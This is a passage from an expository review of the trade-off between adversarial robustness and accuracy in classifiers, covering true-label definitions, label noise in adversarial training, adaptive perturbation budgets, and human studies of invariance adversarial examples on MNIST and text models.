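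They checked this on 100,000 points from two squares separated by a gap of width 2. Points in the right-hand square were positive 70% of the time, and points in the left-hand square 30% of the time, so the lowest possible error was 30%. Linear classifiers trained with the fixed-label objective reached this error for every budget up to 1, half the width of the gap. For larger budgets, their error could exceed 30% only when λ was large.

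If no Bayes-optimal rule satisfies the margin condition, a large enough λ always makes some less accurate classifier the minimiser. Let q be the smallest share of inputs that violate the condition under any Bayes-optimal rule. Each such rule has a fixed-label adversarial risk of at least q/2, because the recorded label matches the rule's answer at least half the time. A constant classifier has no adversarial risk, and its ordinary risk is at most 1, so its total is lower than any Bayes-optimal rule's once λ exceeds 2/q. In the narrow-interval example q is 12.5%, so the theorem guarantees this only for λ above 16. But "always negative" already has the lower total once λ exceeds 0.2, because λ times 12.5% is then greater than its 2.5% error.

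Suggala and colleagues cited a user study suggesting that CIFAR-10 does not satisfy the condition for L∞ changes larger than 0.1, about three times the usual limit of 8/255. They left open whether real image datasets satisfy it at the usual limits.

### The choice of reference classifier

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues and the first theorem of Suggala and colleagues are both valid and compatible with each other. Whether the constructed task has a trade-off depends on what counts as the true label of an attacked input.

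In an attacked input, the first feature points to one class and the weak features point to the other. The Bayes-optimal classifier relies mainly on the weak features, because together they are right more often, so the attack changes its prediction. If this classifier is the reference classifier, the attack has changed the true label, and an accurate model should change its prediction too. The trade-off then disappears, as the first theorem implies.

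A person who cannot perceive changes of 0.06 might judge only by the first feature. If this person is the reference classifier, the attack preserves the true label, and a model that changes its answer has made a real mistake. But this reference classifier is only 95% accurate and is not Bayes-optimal, so the first theorem does not apply. Suggala and colleagues recognise that a trade-off returns in such cases. The Bayes-optimal rule has lower ordinary risk, the reference classifier has lower adversarial risk, and λ determines the balance between the two risks. In this task, copying the reference classifier lowers accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Following the weak features gives an adversarial risk of about 95%, so copying is better for any λ above roughly 0.05.

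Suggala and colleagues consider a Bayes-optimal reference classifier reasonable because, in many tasks, the people who judge altered inputs also supplied the original labels. That argument is strong when the label records what someone saw in a picture, but weaker when it comes from another source, such as a biopsy used to label a medical scan. A model might then predict the label from details that no person can see, and an attacker could alter those details without changing any person's judgement.

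### Why accurate models still need adversarial training

The first theorem has the surprising implication that if there is only one Bayes-optimal rule, ordinary training should be enough to produce a robust classifier, since minimising ordinary error leads to that same rule. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) still treats as open whether maximising correct predictions would by itself solve the problem of adversarial examples. Suggala and colleagues explain that the implication fails in practice because the theorem assumes unlimited data and a free choice among all classifiers. They give three results for data in which each class follows a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions.

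The first concerns classifiers that can use only half of the features. The most accurate of these has an error rate within 10 percentage points of the optimum, but its adversarial risk can exceed 95%, even when the budget per feature shrinks as 1/√d.

In the second, the classifier can use every feature but puts small weights on irrelevant ones. With 10,000 irrelevant features and a weight of 0.01 on each, the sum of their random contributions has a standard deviation of 1. This barely affects accuracy if the relevant features separate the classes well. An attacker who moves each irrelevant feature by 0.1 in the worst direction shifts the sum by 10, which can overwhelm the relevant features. The Bayes-optimal answer does not change, because it does not depend on the irrelevant features. Suggala and colleagues show that such a classifier can be within 2 percentage points of the lowest possible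 error and still have an adversarial risk of at least 95%.

The third result applies when some features are zero in every ordinary input, as when images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. The weights on those features do not affect how ordinary inputs are classified, so many rules are equally accurate. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, leaves these weights at their random starting values. It reaches a Bayes-optimal rule, but an attacker can exploit the random weights by making the unused features non-zero. Adversarial risk is again at least 95% with high probability. A robust rule would have the same ordinary accuracy, so the training objective has to include altered inputs.

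All three are cases of real adversarial examples, in which the model's prediction changes but the reference classifier's does not. Using true labels therefore removes one reason for the trade-off, but adversarial training is still needed.

Even adversarial training may not reach the best classifier for its own objective. Training minimises a smooth loss instead of counting errors. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, reviews a proof that no convex loss is reliable for every distribution under the fixed-label definition. In the standard counterexample, both classes are spread evenly over the same ball of radius ε. A model scores every point slightly above zero except the centre, which it scores slightly below zero. As the scores shrink towards zero, the loss approaches its minimum. But an attacker can move any input to the centre or away from it,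 so the robust error stays at 100%, compared with 50% for a model that always predicts the same class. Frank describes such distributions as atypical. The theorem of Suggala and colleagues for the logistic loss also excludes this one, because each class has a probability of exactly one half at every point.

### Copied labels as a source of noise

Adversarial training gives each altered image the label of its original. In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue that this introduces errors even if the most probable class never changes. They treat the true label as a set of probabilities, one for each class. For example, an image that is certainly a cat might have only a 90% probability of being a cat after it is altered. Labelling a large set of such images "cat" would make about 10% of the labels wrong.

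They prove that the share of wrong labels is at least the average distance between the true class probabilities before and after the attack, minus a small allowance for sampling. For small budgets, the main term of their bound is proportional to the budget and to the average uncertainty about the original labels. This kind of noise depends on the probabilistic view of labels, so there would be no errors if a labelling oracle returned "cat" for all the altered images.

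Dong and colleagues use label noise to explain robust overfitting, in which a model's accuracy under attack on test images peaks during training and then declines. They made targeted changes to a fixed set of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and trained a network on them with standard training. The network clearly overfitted when the changes had a budget of 16/255. It did not overfit on the unaltered images or on images with random noise of up to 80/255, which they assume leaves the true class probabilities unchanged. This is indirect evidence for the label-noise explanation, since targeted changes differ from random noise in other ways that could affect what a network learns.

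To reduce the noise, they train one model adversarially, then use its class probabilities on altered images as labels for a second model. They adjust how confident these probabilities are and mix them with the recorded label, choosing both settings automatically from altered validation images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 41.42% to 48.80% at the end of training and from 47.35% to 49.05% at its peak. Clean accuracy at that peak rose from 82.67% to 84.26%.

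In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain the same decline without assuming that labels have changed. They tracked the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 training images, ranked by how often a model got them wrong during training. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, accuracy on attacked versions of the hard images began to rise, while accuracy on attacked test images began to fall rapidly. Accuracy on the easy images did not change. They conclude that the network was memorising the labels of hard images. To counter this, they move part of each label's probability to the other classes, and move more for harder images.

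In the theoretical model, a hard example is one close to the classifier's decision boundary, and an attack increases the difficulty of hard examples more than that of easy ones. If the classifier's boundary is near the true one, an attack is also most likely to make the true labels of hard examples uncertain. Both explanations therefore predict that softer labels will help, so the success of either method does not show which explanation is right.

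### Changing the target

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, build the changing probabilities into the training objective. Let p(y|x) be the true class probabilities for x, let m(y|x) be the model's, and let KL be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same. The usual objective and their replacement, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), are

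$$
\begin{aligned}
R_{\text{fixed}}&=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{x'\in B(x)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,m(y|x')\big)\right]\\
R_{\text{SCORE}}&=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{x'\in B(x)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x')\,\|\,m(y|x')\big)\right]
\end{aligned}
$$

Two neighbouring images might be cats with probabilities of 90% and 70%. Under the usual objective, the target for both images is 90% when the test starts from the first image and 70% when it starts from the second. No model can match both targets, so even a model that outputs the true probabilities has some error. Under SCORE, the target is 90% for the first image and 70% for the second, so that model has zero error.

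SCORE is hard to minimise directly, because the true probabilities of altered images are unknown. Pang and colleagues get around this by replacing KL with a distance D that obeys the triangle inequality, which gives

$$\left|R_{\text{fixed}}-C\right|\le R_{\text{SCORE}}\le R_{\text{fixed}}+C,\qquad C=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{x'\in B(x)}D\big(p(y|x),p(y|x')\big)\right]$$

The constant C measures how much the true probabilities change within the budget, regardless of the model. The upper bound means that reducing the fixed-label error can also reduce SCORE. This helps only up to a point, because the lower bound forces SCORE above zero once the fixed-label error falls below C. In a one-dimensional simulation where C was about 0.12, SCORE began to rise when the fixed-label error fell to about that level. This effect is another possible explanation of robust overfitting.

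The narrow-interval example fits these bounds if D is 1 for different labels and 0 for equal ones, which makes C 12.5%. "Always negative" has a fixed-label error of 2.5%, which is 10 points below C, so its SCORE must be at least 10%. Its actual SCORE is 12.5%, because an attacker can make the true label positive for that share of inputs. The true rule has a fixed-label error equal to C and a SCORE of zero.

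For real images, Pang and colleagues found that training with plain distances worked poorly, so they used squared error instead. The table compares clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. TRADES, from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), is a form of adversarial training with separate loss terms for accuracy and robustness. The larger network was also trained on a million generated images.

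| Training | Clean, KL-based loss | Clean, squared error | AutoAttack, KL-based loss | AutoAttack, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training, small network | 82.46% | 82.80% | 48.39% | 49.63% |
| TRADES, small network | 81.47% | 83.75% | 49.14% | 49.57% |
| TRADES, larger network | 85.97% | 88.10% | 60.73% | 61.51% |

The squared-error figures for the small network also reflect a cap on the loss. The improvements are consistent, but the experiments do not test whether a model follows changes in the true label. Pang and colleagues assume that the most probable class stays the same throughout the perturbation set, so they can use the standard fixed-label test. The model still learns from recorded labels. They acknowledge that a trade-off remains in practice and suggest that limited training data could cause it.

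### Changing the budget

A single budget can be too large where classes are close together and needlessly small where they are far apart. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, let the budget vary from input to input. Their ideal classifier, the neighbourhood-preserving Bayes-optimal classifier, gives the Bayes-optimal answer wherever data can occur. Elsewhere it copies the answer from the nearest such point.

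Each input x has its own perturbation set, which contains every point closer to x than to any input of the opposite class. In the narrow-interval example, the set for x = 0.02 runs from 0.01 to 0.035, halfway to the boundary on each side. The set for x = −0.5 includes everything below −0.25. The true rule is correct throughout every such set, so it has perfect robust accuracy.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that their classifier is always as accurate on these sets as the Bayes-optimal classifier is on unaltered inputs. They also prove that no equally accurate classifier can be robust on strictly larger sets around every input. Some simple learning methods approach this ideal as the data grow, including nearest-neighbour classification, which takes a vote among the k closest of n training examples. Ordinary accuracy requires only that k grows without limit while k/n shrinks to zero. For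 the robust ideal, k must also grow faster than the logarithm of n, because the vote has to be right across a whole region, not just at typical inputs.

In *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, Chowdhury and Urner (2021) first ask how large a uniform budget can safely be. They define the margin rate Φ(r) as the share of inputs within distance r of the Bayes-optimal boundary. If Φ(r) is at most 1%, the most accurate rule has a robust error within 1 percentage point of the lowest possible, and the most robust rule has an ordinary error within 1 point of the lowest possible. In the narrow-interval example, Φ(r) is 12.5% at a budget of 0.1 and falls to 1% only when the budget is cut to 0.005.

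Exceeding the safe budget even slightly can have a large effect. Suppose half of all inputs are at 0 and negative, and the other half are at 1 and positive. With a budget just under 0.5, the rule "positive from 0.5 upward" has no robust error. At 0.51 the two perturbation sets overlap, and this rule fails on every input. The lowest possible robust error is now 50%, which a rule that always gives the same answer achieves. Chowdhury and Urner prove that, for some well-separated distributions, the most accurate rule and the most robust rule can disagree on half of all inputs once the budget passes the safe limit.

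Chowdhury and Urner propose a loss that requires a classifier to keep its prediction constant around x as far as the Bayes-optimal rule does. Since that rule is unknown, they estimate the distance from the training set. Each example gets a radius of at most half the distance to the nearest example with a different label, so regions around examples of different classes never overlap. They then train on random points from each region, giving each point the label of the example at the region's centre. They prove that a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point still approaches zero error with this extra data, if each input has only one possible label. The number of examples in their guarantee grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and their experiments use synthetic data.

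Half the distance to the nearest example with a different label is not always a safe radius for images. Even for the pair of digits in Goodfellow's table that differ in the fewest pixels, this rule would allow about 31 pixels to change, more than Tramèr and colleagues needed to turn a 3 into a 5. An adaptive radius prevents contradictions between training examples, but the true label can still change in the space between them.

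### Recent attempts to recover the lost accuracy

Later work adapts the budget to the model's decision boundary. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified CIFAR-10 training images that the model classified correctly but that an attack could make it misclassify with a tenth of the usual budget of 8/255. Reducing the changes to these images to that tenth, or to zero, barely affected robustness but did affect clean accuracy. Making the same reductions for the other images greatly weakened robustness. The team therefore uses a small fixed budget for images near the boundary. Some earlier methods gave such images more weight, while others gave them less weight or smaller changes.

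This result shows that a uniform budget wastes effort on some images, but not that their true labels had changed. An image can be close to a model's boundary because the boundary is in the wrong place. Wang and colleagues blame a mismatch between changes in the image and changes in the network's internal representation of it. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) attributes the lost accuracy to training too hard on altered images that the model misclassifies. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) also points to misclassified images, as well as low-confidence ones, and adjusts both the budget and the label for each image. It still describes the trade-off in existing methods as significant.

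The RobustBench results suggest that much of the accuracy loss at a budget of 8/255 is avoidable. On clean images, the top entry is only about one percentage point less accurate than the ordinary model on the list. The comparison is rough, because the two models differ in more than adversarial training. But the top entry has both high clean accuracy and the best fixed-label score, so the fixed-label definition does not require a large loss at this budget. At larger budgets, where an attacker can change the true labels of more images, the fixed-label objective can favour a less accurate model however much data is available.

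## Can a model be too robust?

A model is too robust if its prediction stays the same after the true label has changed, for example if it still classifies an image of a 3 as a 3 after someone has redrawn it as a 5. Researchers call an altered input that exposes this mistake an invariance adversarial example. They have been making such images since 2018, partly to test whether training for robustness makes the mistake more common.

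### Different images with the same output

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) introduced the idea in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, with no limit on the size of the change. To find out how much of an image can change while a network's output stays exactly the same, they built an invertible network, which turns an image into an equally long list of numbers and can turn the list back into the image. The network classifies using only some of these numbers, the class scores (ten for MNIST and 1,000 for ImageNet).

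The attack takes the class scores from one image and the ignored numbers from another, then runs the network backwards. The resulting image looks like the second but has exactly the first image's scores for all 1,000 classes. This worked for almost any pair of images, even when they showed different things. The network was about as accurate on ImageNet as some standard ones, and a similar attack succeeded on a standard network that is not invertible.

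Jacobsen and colleagues put much of the blame on cross-entropy, the usual training loss. It rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label, but not for using all the evidence in the image. They showed this by adding one pixel to each MNIST training image, whose position revealed the digit. A standard network made no errors on these images. Without the extra pixel, it misclassified 73.8%, although the digits were unchanged.

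As a remedy, they added a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored numbers, and trained the main network to make that classifier fail. This pushes information about the class into the scores. In the extra-pixel test, the invertible network's error fell from 57.1% to 34.7%. In a harder version, where background textures revealed the digit during training, the error fell from 73.7% to 60.0%.

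Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, compared this kind of invariance with human perception. Starting from correctly classified CIFAR-10 photographs, Borji searched for changes of at least a chosen L2 distance that left the model's answer unchanged. The search nearly always succeeded, and the model remained almost fully confident. In a pilot with five people, their accuracy fell from 85% on the original photographs to 8% at a distance of 16, where they chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time. The search succeeded just as often on an adversarially trained network with 45% robust accuracy as on an undefended one.

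The pilot was very small, with 12 judgements at the largest distance. Most of the images at that distance also seem to have lost their class without gaining a new one, so no answer from the model would have been right. The results show that both ordinary and robust models can be confident about images that people cannot recognise, but they are not evidence that either kind of model still answers "cat" when a cat has been changed into a dog.

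Tramèr and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the altered image to belong to a different class, and they also limit the size of the change. Without that limit, an attacker could start from any 3 and replace it with an unaltered 8 that the model already mistakes for a 3, which would reveal only an ordinary error. With both restrictions, an invariance adversarial example is an over-robust example whose new true label is an actual class.

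### Why no single budget is safe

Suppose that changing 20 particular pixels turns a 3 into a 5, while adding 40 scattered specks leaves it clearly a 3. With a budget below 40 pixels, a model can pass the fixed-label test and still misread the speckled 3. With a budget of 20 or more, it must label the 5 as a 3 to pass. No budget rules out both errors. Choosing a different budget for each image does not help, because the conflict arises around a single image.

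Tramèr and colleagues call a distance measure "aligned" with the labelling oracle if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. If a measure is not aligned, some image has the same problem as the 3 in this example. The usual pixel distances are not aligned.

They prove that finding a perfectly aligned distance measure is as hard as solving the classification task. With an aligned distance, anyone could store one example of each digit and give a new image the label of the closest example. That label would always be right, because the example of the correct digit would be closer than the other nine. Conversely, a perfect classifier provides an aligned distance, which is 0 between two images that it puts in the same class and 1 otherwise.

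This argument concerns only what a distance-based test can require. A model that always gave the true label would still classify both the speckled 3 and the 5 correctly.

The same five researchers had given a geometric example of the two failures in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019). Each point lies on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and a classifier predicts which one. It measures the point's distance from the centre but leaves out 10 of the 500 coordinates. It is almost always right on ordinary test points.

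An attacker can start from the outer sphere and shift some of a point's length into the ignored coordinates. The point stays on the outer sphere, but the classifier now measures a shorter length and labels it "inner". This is an ordinary adversarial example. Starting from the inner sphere, the attacker can increase only the ignored coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere. The classifier's measurement does not change, so it still labels the point "inner". This is an invariance adversarial example. Each attack fails from the other sphere, so a test that uses only one of them misses the errors on one sphere.

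### Redrawing digits within the budget

Robustness in the usual sense can lead to this mistake, as in a simple digit classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying an image. Nearly all MNIST pixels are already black or white, so changes of less than about 0.5 rarely affect the rounded image, and the classifier is very robust. But an attacker can add a grey stroke with a brightness of 0.4 to the black background so that a person reads a different digit, and the rounding removes the stroke. In one of the 2019 paper's examples, a 1 and a 4 become identical after rounding.

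To test real models, Tramèr and colleagues needed altered digits that people would read differently. Their automated attack for changing as few pixels as possible works as follows, using an 8 as the starting image:

1. Collect the training images of every other digit, leaving out the 20% that are least typical.
2. Make many versions of each by rotating it up to 20 degrees, shifting it up to 6 pixels, slanting it up to 20% and resizing it up to 50%. These adjustments should not change which digit it is.
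3. Find the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. In their illustration, it is a 3.
4. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the brightness range, and group them into clusters.
5. Apply every combination of clusters to the 8. Three clusters give eight candidate images.
6. Score the candidates with a generative model that estimates how plausible each one is as an image of the new digit, and use the scores to select one.

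The last three steps remove unnecessary changes. In the illustration, only one cluster is needed to make the 8 look like a 3. The refinements halve the number of changed pixels on average, and the successful images differ from their originals in about 26 of 784 pixels.

A simpler version handles L∞ budgets. The researchers choose a promising target digit, such as a 7 or a 4 for an image of a 1, and align a training image of that digit in the same way. They then move every pixel towards the aligned image by at most 0.3 or 0.4.

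Neither version uses the model under test, so the researchers could collect human labels once and reuse the images for every model. They made 100 images for each combination of version and budget. One researcher also altered 50 test images by hand to try to change the digit, using an editor that enforced the limit.

### What people saw

Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% agreed on a new digit. Everyone gave the same answer for 98 of the 100 unaltered images, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

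| Alteration | Automated | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels changed (L0) | 55% | – |
| Every pixel within 0.3 (L∞) | 21% | 26% |
| Every pixel within 0.4 (L∞) | 37% | 88% |

For the few-pixel attack, people still agreed on the original digit for 34 of the 100 images. The 2019 paper appears to describe the same study, but its text reports that only 48 of the 100 images met the 70% threshold, and only 14 at a budget of 0.3. The higher figures probably count images for which the most common answer was a new digit, since the team used that criterion to select images for testing models.

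These percentages are best read as minimums, because a failed attempt does not prove that no allowed change would work. The hand-made images show how much the automated attack missed at 0.4. They also give a rough estimate of the share of inputs whose true label an attacker can change, which limits how far fixed-label and error-region scores can differ. At 0.4, that share is at least 88% in this small sample, so a model could score very well under one definition and very badly under the other.

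### How often models agreed with people

The researchers then ran several models on the automated images that people had relabelled, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the new digit. ABS (analysis by synthesis) and Binary-ABS are robust models from earlier work, and "sparse" is a model designed to withstand changes to a few pixels.

| Model | Few pixels | Within 0.3 | Within 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
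| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Sparse | 38% | 19% | 27% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ budget of 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, L2 budget of 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

Every robust model agreed with people less often than the undefended one did. Binary-ABS has a robust accuracy of 60% in a fixed-label test at a budget of 0.4, but it gave the right answer for only 8% of the relabelled images at that budget. Some of the other comparisons use changes that a model was never designed to withstand, such as L∞ changes of 0.4 for the model trained for an L2 budget.

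The undefended model's advantage is less certain than it looks in the table. The 0.3 column covers only 21 images, so the undefended model's 33% is seven images. The 2019 paper's undefended model scored 54% on the few-pixel images, slightly below ABS, and 0% at 0.3, no better than the robust models.

Tramèr and colleagues got better evidence by comparing networks of one type, trained with L∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4. As the training budget rose, the networks did better in the usual test but agreed with people less often on the relabelled images. Under an ordinary attack with a budget of 0.3, for example, robust accuracy was 0% after training at 0.1, 6% at 0.2, 92% at 0.3 and 93% at 0.4. Networks trained to resist changes to a few pixels showed the same pattern.

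The model with a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4 shows the problem most clearly. On all 100 automated images at that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time. (The 63% is from the paper's results section; the introduction gives 60%.) On the 50 hand-made images, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits.

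We would expect these scores from a model that never changes its answer. People relabelled 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-made ones, so a model that always repeated the original label would agree with them on about 63% and 12%. The certificate is correct, but if someone can change the digit within the budget, it also proves that the model will be wrong, and an attacker can know this without running the model.

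### Are the budgets simply too large?

One could object that these results are due more to the large budgets used on MNIST than to robustness itself. A budget of 0.3 or 0.4 is 76 to 102 brightness steps, compared with eight in the usual CIFAR-10 test. Eight steps are unlikely to change what most photographs show. On this view, using smaller budgets on MNIST would solve the problem, which is minor in the rest of the field.

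Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which models had become robust to sizeable changes. They expected the same trade-off to appear elsewhere as robustness improved. *Generating Invariance-Based Adversarial Examples* (Merkle, Sirbu and colleagues, 2024) used eye-tracking data from 25 people to make such examples from more complex images, and concluded that doing so is possible but takes care.

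A second reply is that even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 were worse than an undefended network at recognising the new digits. But the test images had changes of 0.3 or 0.4, far beyond those budgets, so the result does not show that a change of 0.1 can alter a digit's true label, or that fixed-label scores at 0.1 are wrong.

It does show that over-robustness extends further than useful robustness. Training at 0.2 gives a network almost no protection against ordinary attacks at 0.3, yet it makes the network more likely to miss a real change of digit at 0.3 or above. A small budget can therefore make the test valid, but the trained model can still miss real changes beyond that budget.

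### Why test accuracy does not reveal the problem

An over-robust model can classify unaltered images very accurately. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a constructed task, adapted from one Tsipras and colleagues used to prove a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Each input has a true label, +1 or −1. The first feature is 0.5 for one label and −0.5 for the other, so its sign alone determines the label. The second feature is 1 or −1, and in the world at large it matches the label only slightly more often than chance, say 50.5% of the time. Many other features are also very weakly related to the label.

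People who assemble datasets tend to leave out odd cases. In the constructed task, this makes the second feature match the class much more often, say 99% of the time, so a classifier can now do well by using either feature. The table compares the two rules on the tidied data when an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.99. It leaves out the small share of labelling errors in the original task.

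| Rule | Accuracy without an attack | Fixed-label robust accuracy | Accuracy under attack with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the first feature (the truth) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Use the second feature | 99% | 99% | 0% |

The attacker can reverse the sign of the first feature, because 0.99 is greater than 0.5, but not that of the second. The fixed-label test therefore always marks the true rule wrong, although its new answer is correct. The second rule keeps its answer even though the true class has changed, and scores 99%. Training for robustness at this budget will produce the second rule.

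Ordinary test accuracy barely reveals the mistake, because the test data were cleaned in the same way as the training data, so the two features nearly always agree. To expose it, someone has to change the first feature, leave the second alone and check the new true label.

The tidying can also cause the opposite failure. The most accurate rule for the tidied data also uses the many weak features, so very small changes can make it fail, as in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. Over-robustness and ordinary adversarial examples can therefore both come from features that predict the label in a dataset but do not determine it.

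MNIST has features like the second one. Its digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so even an infinitely large version of the dataset might not contain the greyish redrawn digits from the attack. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the number of pixels brighter than one half is a fairly good clue to whether an MNIST digit is an 8, and that changes of 0.4 do not destroy this clue. The same count would be a poor clue for handwriting in general.

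### Training against both failures

If the trouble comes from features that should not matter, varying them during training should help. In the constructed task, giving the second feature random values would force a model to rely on the first. For digits, Tramèr and colleagues used small rotations and shifts, which don't change the digit. They trained networks on images that they first transformed this way and then attacked within an L∞ budget.

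These networks matched people's labels for the relabelled images at 0.4 more often than networks trained without the movements did. It was also harder for them to reach a high fixed-label score at large budgets, which is a good sign if such a score requires wrong answers. But the ones trained with large budgets still matched people's labels less often than an undefended network did.

A more direct approach is to train the model on redrawn digits with their new labels. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) made 500 images with the automated attack, asked ten people to label them, and used the most common answer for each. They tested the resulting models on 100 hand-made images from the earlier study.

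| Training | Unaltered digits | Ordinary attack at 0.3 | Hand-made images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then redrawn digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds of example together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Adversarial training reduced agreement with people from 80.0% to 57.9%, which supports the trade-off that Tramèr and colleagues found. Training on the redrawn digits afterwards recovered some of that agreement, but the model lost much of its robustness to ordinary attacks. Training on both kinds of example together gave a better balance. Compared with adversarial training alone, it lost about 10 percentage points against ordinary attacks and gained 13 on the hand-made images.

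Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on which attacks the model will face. If the two kinds are equally common, combined training averages 75%, only slightly above the 73.4% for adversarial training alone. Rauter and colleagues calculate that combined training is the best of these options when between 43% and 90% of attacks change the true label.

The human labels were important. Training the standard model further with labels supplied by the algorithm instead reduced its accuracy on unaltered digits to 7.9%. The combined method's scores also rose and fell during training. At one point the model reached 87% against ordinary attacks and 76% on the hand-made images, so stopping at the right time might give a much better result. The experiments used one small network and only 500 redrawn digits, all from MNIST.

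Having people label altered images throughout training would be too expensive for larger problems, so *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) uses substitutes for human judgement. It trains CIFAR-10 models to withstand changes of up to 16/255, twice the usual limit. At that limit, some altered photographs begin to look like another class, and standard adversarial training loses much of its clean accuracy.

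Their method treats changes of up to 12/255 in the usual way. For larger changes, it alternates between two kinds of altered image. The first kind comes from an attack that raises the model's loss while keeping the image similar to the original, as measured using a network's internal features. The method assumes that these images still belong to their original class, so it trains the model to give them the same answer as the original.

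The second kind comes from an ordinary attack on the model during training. Large attacks on a robust model tend to make an image look like another class, so the method does not require the model to give the original answer. Because the true label of the attacked image is missing, the method uses as its target a mixture of the model's predictions for the original image and for a version altered at least as heavily.

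On a small network, clean accuracy was 80.2%, compared with 80.5% for the best earlier method the team tested. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 rose from 49.9% to 50.9%. At 16/255, accuracy rose from 27.2% to 29.6% under two attacks that the team consider unlikely to change the class. A larger network improved more at 16/255, from 30.9% to 35.3%. All these tests use the original labels, so they measure robustness to changes that are assumed to preserve the class, but not whether the model gives the right answer when the class changes.

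The trade-off also appears in models that classify text. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) studies a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. An ordinary attack replaces words with synonyms, which should leave the answer the same, while an invariance attack replaces one word with its opposite, which should usually change the answer. In one example, the claim that employers drive follows from a sentence about employers who still drive. When "employers" was changed to "employee" in the claim, the model was still 99.5% confident that the claim followed.

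The team trained BERT, a language model, with SAFER, a method that randomly replaces words with synonyms during training. The success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36% to 11%, but the success rate of antonym attacks rose from 56% to 63%. For RoBERTa, a related model, the synonym rate fell from 31% to 10% and the antonym rate rose from 56% to 67%.

A milder form of adversarial training reduced the success rate of synonym attacks on BERT to about 22% without raising that of antonym attacks, which stayed at about 57%. Greater robustness to synonym attacks therefore does not always make a model more vulnerable to antonym attacks, although the two training methods differ in more than strength. BERT already failed on more than half of the antonym attacks before any robustness training, so training that raises this rate worsens an existing weakness.

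Chen and colleagues try to reduce both failures by training on both kinds of altered sentence. Their method moves the model's internal representation of a sentence closer to that of its synonym version and further from that of its antonym version. With the better of two variants, antonym attacks on BERT succeeded 34% of the time and synonym attacks 26%, and accuracy on the original sentences did not fall. Both rates are lower than after normal training, but the model is still much easier to fool with synonyms than the one trained with SAFER.

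## Who decides the true label of an altered input?

In the MNIST study of over-robustness, an altered digit had a new true label if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on one. Under that rule, people's judgments determine the true label. Other researchers treat the label as a fact that is independent of people's judgments and that people can get wrong, or define it as the most probable class given the process that generates the data. These three standards usually give the same label for an ordinary photograph but can give different labels once it is altered.

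### People, facts and probabilities

*MagNet* (Meng, 2017), a defence against adversarial examples, defines the ground truth for a task as "human's prevailing judgment". This definition makes most sense for images, because the class "dog" in an image dataset means roughly whatever people recognise as a dog, and people usually supplied the labels the model learned from. People can also label images that no dataset contains, and Tramèr and colleagues rely on this for their labelling oracle. They assume that people agree about many inputs that never occur in the data. Such inputs are missing because developers clean their datasets and because adversarial examples may never arise naturally.

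People's judgements also depend on what they know and can see. Goodfellow notes that people are not very good at recognising some ImageNet classes, such as the dhole, a wild dog. A vision model tagged his photograph of an apple in a mesh bag only as "material". His family could tell it showed fruit, but apple was just their best guess. The right answer was apple because the bag contained an apple, and it would still have been apple if they had guessed peach.

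Goodfellow defines a mistake as a departure from "some absolute standard of correct behavior", which human labellers only approximate. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, give two arguments for this view. First, some tasks clearly have such a standard, because whether a number is prime doesn't depend on what people guess at a glance. Second, if human judgement defined the right answer, nobody could make an adversarial example for people, because their answers would be right by definition.

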